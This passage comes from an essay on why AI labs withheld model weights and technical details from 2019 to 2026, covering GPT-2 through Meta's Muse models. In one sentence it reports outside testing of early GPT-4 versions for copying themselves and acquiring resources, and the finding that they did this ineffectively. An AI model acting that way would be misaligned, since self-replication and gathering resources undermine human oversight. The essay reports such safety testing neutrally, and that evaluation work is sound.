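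The monitoring could not detect private use. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The results also don't show whether the delay prevented harm or whether few people wanted to abuse the model in the first place.

The delay did little to stop other developers. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a replica and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released theirs in August, partly to show that others could build one. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and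 the Allen Institute for AI each held back some of their larger models. By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it was completing its release plan mainly to give the field a test case.

These replications suggest that OpenAI could gain little time by withholding a model once it had published a good description of it. They also show that some developers were willing to withhold their own models without a contract or law requiring it, as long as they accepted the reason. But Solaiman and colleagues found such coordination difficult because they could seldom learn how far other teams had got with their replicas. Labs usually keep results private until they publish a paper. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon others would build something similar.

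In a March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment. A developer who expected this would treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, accused it of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and learned from each, as it did with later models. The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the immediate reason for the caution. They discuss spam, fake news and impersonation at length but do not mention a sudden leap to AGI.

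### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. According to an essay carried by Zeus News, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the lab of using the danger as clickbait for the media. The digital-rights group EFF wrote that OpenAI should not have hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it should have withheld the model. Solaiman and colleagues later gave this criticism some support by attributing forum discussions of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement.

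Others took the capability more seriously. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence in 2016, and described being shocked by GPT-2's story about unicorns. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce. The Gradient also published a piece urging OpenAI to release everything.

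OpenAI answered that it was running an important experiment in responsible publication, according to MIT Technology Review. The partnerships, the monitoring and the full release in November are hard to explain as a stunt, because they took months of work and attracted far less attention than the original warning. But OpenAI had a reason to welcome attention in February, because it was raising money. It announced a company that could take investment 25 days after announcing GPT-2. A warning can help raise money whether or not it is sincere, so the timing does not settle what OpenAI's leaders believed.

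### A company that could raise billions

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he wrote to its leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI was renting computing from Google, the company its founders feared most, and Altman was negotiating to move the work to Microsoft. Fortune (2019) explained in July that corporate labs had a further advantage, because many belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time.

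On March 11, 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the original nonprofit. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and supercomputers, and said no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving its mission. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit. In July, Microsoft said it would invest $1 billion.

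Capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment makes sense only if larger returns are possible. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. Under the rule for withholding, a larger prize makes a lab less willing to help a rival, but expecting an enormous prize does not yet amount to believing that one developer would keep it. The prediction was also useful to tell investors, although Altman assured Musk that the investors all understood they "should never expect a profit".

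OpenAI said that it was focusing on new technologies, "not commercial products", and that its daily work would not change. The draft Altman sent Musk on March 6, within a month of OpenAI withholding GPT-2, said it was "open to non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing", but the version on its website lacks that phrase. A year earlier, Zilis had reported that four or five large corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". OpenAI did not give licensing or investors' possible interest in privileged access as a reason for withholding the model, and it gave up any chance of selling exclusive access when it released the weights in November.

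### Secrecy inside OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with staff, former staff and others. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), she reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half expected it within 15 years. She concluded that competitiveness and pressure for funding had worn away the lab's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) repeats her finding that OpenAI's private conduct did not match its public statements.

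An OpenAI team had been testing how much existing algorithms improve with more data and computing power. Hao reported that the lab kept the results secret for about six months because it considered them its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and those leaving signed nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI then posted a paper in January 2020 with little publicity. Other researchers had published similar results a few months earlier.

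These findings would have helped a rival lab decide what to build next but, unlike the GPT-2 weights, would not have helped anyone write spam. OpenAI had no product that depended on them. A lab that believed in a decisive lead would withhold this kind of result, but so would one that simply wanted to stay ahead for a year or two, attract investors and publish first. Many of Hao's sources spoke anonymously because they lacked permission or feared retaliation, so their accounts of motive are hard to check. OpenAI also published the findings after six months, when they would still have been valuable to a competitor.

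### GPT-3: published methods, private weights

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and most observers were surprised that scaling up this far still brought gains. OpenAI's paper gave the mixture of text used in training, the total computing power, and the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for eight versions of the model. OpenAI left this kind of detail out of its GPT-4 report in 2023.

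Competitors could learn from the paper that OpenAI's strategy of scaling up had worked, and roughly how to repeat it. For a well-funded lab, this was probably worth more than the weights, which would soon be out of date. Publishing the paper was strange if OpenAI's leaders thought they were close to a decisive lead. They may have thought that such a lead was still far off, or that few rivals could afford to follow.

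In June, instead of releasing the weights, OpenAI opened a private test of an application programming interface (API), through which approved customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation. OpenAI said in its announcement that revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. It also said the models were so large and costly to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could use an API. Its third reason was that it could cut off API customers who misused the model, but could not stop misuse by someone who had downloaded a copy.

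OpenAI's argument that an API would limit misuse followed from its experience with GPT-2. Staged release had given the company time to watch for harm, but it could not undo any stage. With an API, it could watch what customers did and change the rules later. That control also let it charge for every request, so the same policy now served both safety and commercial interests. The cost of running the model explains why an API was useful, but not why OpenAI also withheld the weights, since universities and large companies could have run them.

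In September Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. It could build the model directly into its own products, while other customers continued to use the API. None of the safety arguments for withholding the model required exclusivity. The licence was valuable only while nobody else could obtain the weights, so OpenAI now had a business obligation to keep them private, in addition to its earlier reasons. It had no such obligation with GPT-2, which it released in full after nine months.

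### The motive each document names

In February 2019, OpenAI publicly gave misuse as its only reason for withholding a model. In June 2020, it cited revenue, practicality and misuse. It did not mention keeping a lead over rivals in either announcement. That motive appears in Karpathy's private email and in the accounts Hao gathered from inside the lab, but in both cases it could mean either ordinary competition or a contest with one lasting winner.

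| Document | What it concerns | Motive named |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's email, January 2018 | Research in the open | Competition: Google can use the results at greater scale |
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | Less publishing in future | Safety and security |
| GPT-2 announcement, February 2019 | Weights, data and training code | Safety: deception, abuse and spam |
| OpenAI LP announcement, March 2019 | A new company; nothing on publishing | Capital for computing and staff |
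| Hao's investigation, February 2020 | Six months' secrecy about scaling results | Competitive advantage |
| API announcement, June 2020 | GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers only | Revenue, wider access for small firms, control of misuse |

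## ChatGPT and the end of detailed technical reports, 2021–2023

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private in 2020 but published enough detail for a well-funded competitor to build something similar. By the spring of 2023, it had stopped publishing that much, and Google had told its researchers to turn their work into products before publishing it. Anthropic, a newer lab, had by then decided not to publish most of its work on making models more capable, saying that publication would speed up the whole field. OpenAI had not given that reason when it withheld GPT-2 and GPT-3.

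### Anthropic keeps Claude in-house

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2020. Fortune reports that they had left partly because they thought OpenAI put too much emphasis on commercial products. Members of the team had worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and data, and had led the training of GPT-3.

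Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) divided the company's research into three types. Capabilities research makes AI better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests how well those methods work. Anthropic regularly published safety research but generally kept capabilities research private because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

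The policy followed from Anthropic's expectations about AI. It thought the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about 1,000-fold in five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. AI was already making AI researchers more productive, which could make progress especially fast. Nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably well, and rapid progress might set off races in which companies or states deployed systems they could not trust. If all this is right, publishing a method that speeds up every lab by a few months leaves a few months less for safety research.

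Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a finished model. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. A model that is not far ahead of public ones surprises competitors less, so releasing it should do less to speed them up.

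Any lab that wanted to stay ahead would keep its capabilities research private, whatever it thought about safety. Holding back Claude is better evidence that Anthropic meant what it wrote, because a lab concerned only with winning would have had good reason to sell a model that was ahead of its public competitors. In hindsight, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a famous chatbot months before OpenAI did, but hardly anyone in the spring of 2022 expected a chatbot to become a worldwide success, so the sacrifice probably looked smaller at the time. Anthropic also published this account of its motives only after it had a product to promote.

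It is hard to publish safety research without helping competitors. Anthropic counted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training, as safety research. It acknowledged that others disputed this because the method also has economic value. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT. In the note *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected more broadly that Anthropic had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to accelerate.

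### What Anthropic told investors

A month after publishing its core views, Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen major industries. TechCrunch reported the plans from a pitch deck it obtained for the company's third major funding round, and Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reproduces the start of the story. Anthropic planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, that would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day and would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months.

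In the same deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This is a winner-take-all belief about the market, although the plural "companies" allows for a small group of winners. Anthropic did not predict that any of them would dominate governments.

The prediction gives Anthropic a competitive reason for the secrecy it had justified on safety grounds. If the models of 2025 and 2026 were going to decide which labs led the field, a training method published in 2023 would reach competitors just when it could help them most. The two motives can also support each other. Anthropic had written in March that safety research needed access to the most capable models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers far behind. A lab that believes this, and expects the leaders to be out of reach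 soon, has to be among them to do its safety work.

A pitch deck is weak evidence of what a company believes, because investors pay more for a lead that lasts. But Anthropic did have to spend heavily to act on this view, and the two documents together show that it joined a race despite fearing one. Early leads also did not prove permanent. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up" with Anthropic despite its head start from ChatGPT. This shows that a company could lose a large commercial lead within four years, though it does not refute the forecast, which concerned models of 2025 and later.

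### ChatGPT and Google's published research

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, it and Google had kept different things private. Google published its methods freely, including the transformer architecture that the GPT models use, but kept its chatbots mostly inside the company. OpenAI was more willing to let the public use what it built. TIME noted this difference in a January 2023 profile of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

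While no competitor had a popular product, this arrangement did Google little harm. Its papers attracted researchers and prestige, and its income came from search advertising. ChatGPT showed that another company could use Google's ideas to build something that might replace some searches. Google now risked losing existing business as well as a future prize, so it had reason to become more secretive even if it did not believe in a decisive strategic advantage.

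Google reacted quickly, and by February 2023 O'Brien was describing its efforts as a scramble (*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, 2023). That year Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of AI across the company (Patel, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*). Hassabis later called Google's position a "classic innovator's dilemma", in which a company must risk damaging its own core business, and said, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will" (Fortune, 2026).

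### Hassabis on "freeloaders"

Hassabis had begun to doubt open publication before ChatGPT. In early 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla research, which showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had debated whether it was right to release the work, since less scrupulous companies could use it to build stronger models without safeguards. He said DeepMind went ahead partly because "we weren't the only people to know."

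This is a sound reason to publish if others do know, because a lab gains almost nothing by keeping a widely known result secret. But Hassabis did not say how many others knew, and what other labs know is hard to judge from outside. The argument also becomes weaker as more labs stop publishing.

He then told TIME that DeepMind might soon have to think differently. He said the field was entering an era of "freeloaders", "people who are reading but not contributing to that information base". He included nation states among them, without naming any. TIME understood him to mean that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly.

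The complaint treats publishing as an exchange in which labs share their results and receive those of others, which works as long as most of them contribute. Each lab that stops contributing leaves the others with less reason to continue, even if none of them expects a single winner. Hassabis's reference to states suggests that he also had national rivalry in mind. In May 2023, he said AI with human-level intelligence could be just a few years away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*).

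The date of the interview affects how much of this ChatGPT can explain. The journalist who conducted it later placed it in November 2022, a few weeks before the launch (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). The profile also compares ChatGPT with Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind had not yet released, so some of the reporting must date from after the launch. If the remark about freeloaders comes from the original conversation, Hassabis was reconsidering openness before Google felt any pressure from ChatGPT. His doubts did not extend to all research. DeepMind had recently made AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, freely available to scientists.

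### Products first, papers later

In May 2023 *The Washington Post* reported that Google had changed its publishing rules earlier that year. According to FOX Business' summary of the story, *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, Google's researchers could now release an AI paper only after the company had been given a chance to build the findings into its products. The *Post* relied on people familiar with the meeting at which Google announced the change. Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements* names Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI research, as the person who introduced the new policy.

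According to FOX Business, one reason for the change was concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google Research had published several hundred AI studies since 2019. Google also introduced new performance measures to turn research into products faster.

Dean's instruction fits a commercial motive better than a belief in a decisive lead, because it delays a paper only until Google has had its chance to profit from the idea. Someone who expected the first developer of very advanced AI to win permanently would worry most about publishing methods that speed up the next model, whether or not a product already used them. The accounts do not explain what Google did with research that had no product in prospect, so its researchers may have faced stricter limits in practice. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reported that by 2025 DeepMind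 was imposing a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report describes the model as a transformer trained to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and then adjusted with RLHF. The training data included public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI wrote that it would give no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, given "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

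Three years earlier, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) had included nearly all of these details for GPT-3.

| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller versions | Not given |
| Architecture | 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, with 96 attention heads; two alternating attention patterns | "Transformer-style model" |
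| Training data | Five named collections, with the size and share of each; 300 billion tokens in all | Public and licensed data |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster supplied by Microsoft | Not given |
| Training compute | Total for each model, with the method of calculation | Only relative to GPT-4, which counts as 1 |
| Training settings | Batch size of 3.2 million tokens; learning rate of 0.00006 | Not given |
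| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

A competitor could use the numbers in the middle column to estimate the cost of training a similar model before buying any chips. By a common rule of thumb, training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, which for GPT-3 gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Researchers could also use the numbers to look for mistakes. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the Chinchilla research later indicated that a model of its size should have had far more. Nobody outside OpenAI could check GPT-4 in this way, because its report gives neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens.

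Brown and colleagues had even described how they prepared the data. They began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered it to 570 gigabytes. They removed near-duplicate documents and sampled the collections they considered better more often, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. They admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data and that retraining would have cost too much.

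OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's data, mostly in notes on the tests. It said it had accidentally included parts of one benchmark, BIG-bench, and had deliberately included some training problems from a set of school mathematics questions. Readers needed these facts to interpret the scores, which may be why OpenAI gave them. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI was exaggerating slightly when he complained that OpenAI was disclosing "*nothing*" about its training set.

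### What it still disclosed

One of the report's main technical results shows how OpenAI could describe an achievement and still conceal how to repeat it. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computing power used in training and c is the loss that would remain however much a lab used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made its forecast shortly after the main training run began, and found it highly accurate. It did not publish the values of a, b and c, and its chart measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Competitors learned that such forecasts work over a very large range, which would encourage anyone deciding whether to finance a huge training run. They did not learn how large OpenAI's run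 had been.

OpenAI disclosed much more about what GPT-4 could do. It reported scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam where the model scored in about the top 10 percent, and it released the software it used for testing. A long appendix, the "system card", covered risks from disinformation to weapons. Outside specialists, including the Alignment Research Center, had tested the model. The center found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that the center could not fine-tune those versions and did not test the final one.

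Technical disclosure therefore fell while safety disclosure grew. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for presenting test results, risks and limitations together, and influencing the rest of the industry. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, called the same report a "bad precedent". Both descriptions are accurate, because customers and regulators could learn more about GPT-4's behaviour than they had about GPT-3's, but researchers could learn much less about what caused it.

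### Which safety reason?

OpenAI did not explain in the report how keeping the architecture secret would make anyone safer. Someone who wants to write phishing emails could use the model's weights, but knowing the number of layers would help only an organisation able to train a similar model.

The GPT-4 system card discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that competition could lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it. OpenAI had already spent months on safety work after training the model, and it released GPT-4 without the further delay.

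Acceleration risk is close to the reason Anthropic gave for its own secrecy, and it would justify hiding a training method even from competent, law-abiding competitors. But a lab that kept secrets mainly for this reason would also have to consider the effect of its products. ChatGPT had already spurred Google more than a paper on its architecture plausibly could have. OpenAI withheld the details that would help others build GPT-4, but it still launched the model, which gave competitors a reason to try to match it.

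### Sutskever puts competition first

Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the omissions with two publications at the time of the launch, and both times ranked competition above safety as a reason for them. He told Vincent, in The Verge's *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that almost all of OpenAI had worked for a very long time to make GPT-4 and that "many many companies" wanted to do the same. Safety, he said, was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," but he expected that to change as models became capable of causing great harm.

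Sutskever told Fortune more bluntly that the main reason for the secrecy was that OpenAI worked in "a competitive environment" and hoped to keep other companies from copying GPT-4 quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). He again said safety would become a reason later. The two interviews are not independent evidence, because he gave both within about a day. They are still unusually informative, because Sutskever had good reason to stress safety, the more flattering of the two motives in the written report, and he ranked it second.

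He also told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake: "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it made no sense to open-source AGI if it was going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent". He had already proposed eventual secrecy in January 2016, so this was less of a reversal than it sounded, but the reason had changed. In 2016 he worried about a reckless builder, and the Charter later mentioned only safety and security as reasons to publish less. In 2023 the first reason he gave was competition from companies that wanted to sell the same thing.

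Neither interview contains a clear statement of a winner-take-all belief. Companies in any industry with expensive research normally want to delay imitation, and OpenAI was by then selling GPT-4 through subscriptions and an API. Sutskever's remark about AGI concerned how powerful the technology would be, not whether its first developer would keep that power. He may also have believed that the first developer would keep it, since he had warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship" in 2017, but he did not use that argument to defend the report.

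Kahn saw ChatGPT's public release as a possible source of lasting advantage for OpenAI. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making models do what people want, said that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped to refine GPT-4. Kahn suggested that this could become a "data flywheel", in which more users produce better training data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. If so, a lab could strengthen its lead by releasing a product early while keeping its methods private. The flywheel was Kahn's interpretation, and OpenAI gave no measure of how much the feedback had helped.

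Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a public question session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

### Copyright and outside scrutiny

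Some critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid copyright lawsuits, a reason it had not listed. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, much of it probably under copyright, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing makers of image generators. A company that names its sources makes it easier for their owners to sue. Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was why OpenAI kept its training data secret. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material.

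Legal risk could explain why OpenAI withheld details about its data, but not why it withheld model size or hardware. The omissions are therefore harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have had a different main reason for each item on its list.

Secrecy also had a drawback for safety. Schmidt argued that people need to know what a model was trained on to predict where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Sutskever conceded that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to do so. In the report, OpenAI also promised further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank,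 thought OpenAI's reasons were good but worried about the concentration of power. She wanted independent bodies, not individual companies, to make such decisions.

### "We have no moat"

Not everyone inside the leading companies thought they had a lasting lead to protect. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked Google memo entitled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Luke Sernau, the Google engineer who wrote the memo, argued that volunteers and small groups working with openly available models were catching up with both companies. SemiAnalysis noted that the memo expressed one employee's opinion, not Google's. The memo attracted wide attention, and Fortune ran a newsletter on May 9 about the questions it raised for open-source AI.

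Sernau mainly cited what had happened since the weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, leaked online that March. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted it to follow instructions and made it run on ordinary computers, often for a few hundred dollars or less. Sernau doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was nearly as good. He also thought secrecy would not help much, because researchers regularly moved between companies and took their knowledge with them. He argued that Google would do better to work with the open-source community and let outsiders build on its models.

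The memo, written at almost the same time as Anthropic's forecast to investors, took the opposite view. If Sernau was right, a lab that withheld its methods would lose the benefits of openness and delay its competitors only briefly. But the cheap improvements started from a model that Meta had paid to train, so they showed only that adapting an existing model had become inexpensive. Small groups might still be unable to build the next, much larger model. Anthropic's forecast depended on the cost of that larger model, which the company expected to be a billion dollars. Google kept Dean's instruction to put products before papers.

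## Developers that released model weights and those that stopped, 2023–2026

The leaked LLaMA weights that impressed Luke Sernau at Google also changed policy at Meta, the model's developer. On February 24, 2023, Meta shared LLaMA's code and training details but offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. Someone leaked them a week later. Meta at first fought to remove the copies, but on July 18 it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download (Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2026). The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek also released weights, while OpenAI and Google were disclosing less about their best models.

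Comparing these companies helps test how much beliefs about a lasting lead affect what labs publish. If such beliefs drive secrecy, the heads of labs that release weights should expect leads to be short, and the heads of labs that stop releasing them should have come to expect longer leads.

### Zuckerberg's case for Llama

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the decision in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He expected AI development to remain very competitive, so he argued that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage over the next best models at the time. In the rule for withholding, this amounts to a Δp close to zero.

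He was probably right about the companies ahead of Meta. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days after the first closed model with an equal or better score. The leading labs gained little from a model no better than one already on sale, but smaller competitors gained more because few of them could have paid to train it.

Zuckerberg also gave commercial reasons. Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing weights did not reduce its revenue as it would have reduced OpenAI's. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on another company's closed AI in the same way. Fortune (2024) described the strategy as an expensive attempt to control the platform others build on, with no certain path to profits soon. Meta might therefore have released Llama even if Zuckerberg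 had expected the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, at least while superintelligence seemed distant.

### DeepSeek publishes a method

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the advantage a company gains by keeping its models closed is temporary, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting value lay in its staff and the know-how they accumulated, and that publishing helped the company recruit.

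In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It published the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model to do this using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model four months earlier (130 days, by Raschka's count) without explaining how to train one.

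The paper is better evidence of Liang's sincerity than the weights are, because a lab that hoped to win a decisive race would keep its training methods private. By publishing it, DeepSeek gave its method to its Chinese competitors Alibaba and Moonshot AI, as well as to American labs that probably had something similar already.

DeepSeek disclosed much less about its training data, and other developers of open models were becoming equally reticent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Models whose developers disclosed what training data was available accounted for 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. The study also shows how much influence a company can gain by giving weights away. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's R1 had the most downloads. Chinese models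 accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads in that group and American models for 15.8 percent. Most of the remaining downloads were of models made by unaffiliated users and international groups.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on openness. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that changing the policy was not the company's highest priority. In the same question session, he predicted that OpenAI would build better models than DeepSeek but keep less of a lead than in previous years.

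In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, in versions of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Altman had lowered his estimate of OpenAI's lead before this release, as one would expect if beliefs about leads affect what labs publish. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later and kept its weights private. Google had made a similar choice in 2024 with Gemma, a family of open models built from the same research as its closed Gemini models. Both companies could compete for developers who wanted open weights without giving rivals their best work.

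OpenAI staff continued to warn against open weights. In July 2026 Dean W. Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). By then American companies had mostly stopped releasing leading open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from December 2024 to July 2026, of which only gpt-oss came from outside China.

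### Meta stops and then resumes

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to glimpse its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He still wanted to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but he expected new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) suggested in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* that Meta might be preparing to release less. Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private.

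The timing fits a winner-take-all belief, but Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason and did not mention protecting a lead. Meta's business had also changed. It had assembled a costly superintelligence team, and in 2026 it began offering its models to developers through an API. Free weights could now compete with that service, which weakened one of Zuckerberg's main 2024 arguments for releasing them.

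On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg changed course again. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he wrote that most other labs were building AI for companies and governments, and that institutions would gain power over individuals if those labs led. OpenAI's founders had made much the same argument against Google in 2015. Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, pointed out that Zuckerberg was now challenging the outlook of OpenAI and Anthropic.

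Meta's releases were more cautious than the essay. On the same day, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) described the model as much smaller than rivals' leading models and able to run on a computer with a single graphics card.

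The larger release came on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta gave it extra safety training and said it met the company's thresholds for release. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model. Meta must have kept Muse Wonder's weights private, since it called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model.

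Zuckerberg's public view of leads hardly changed. In 2024 he thought releasing one model would not give away a massive advantage, and in 2026 he argued that technological leads can last only weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta nevertheless went from publishing its best model to withholding it. His statements about leads do not explain the reversal, although he may have had expectations he did not publish. Meta's new commercial interest in its largest models better explains why it releases a small model freely, attaches conditions to a large one and withholds its best.

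Developers who believe that leads are short can also see that as a reason to hurry. Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. If two competitors are only weeks apart, a month's delay is enough to change which one is ahead.

### The ban that Washington did not impose

In his September introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, noted that in the previous six weeks a major US lab had returned to open weights and Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. He did not name the lab, but the description and date fit Meta, which had released Muse Glimmer in August.

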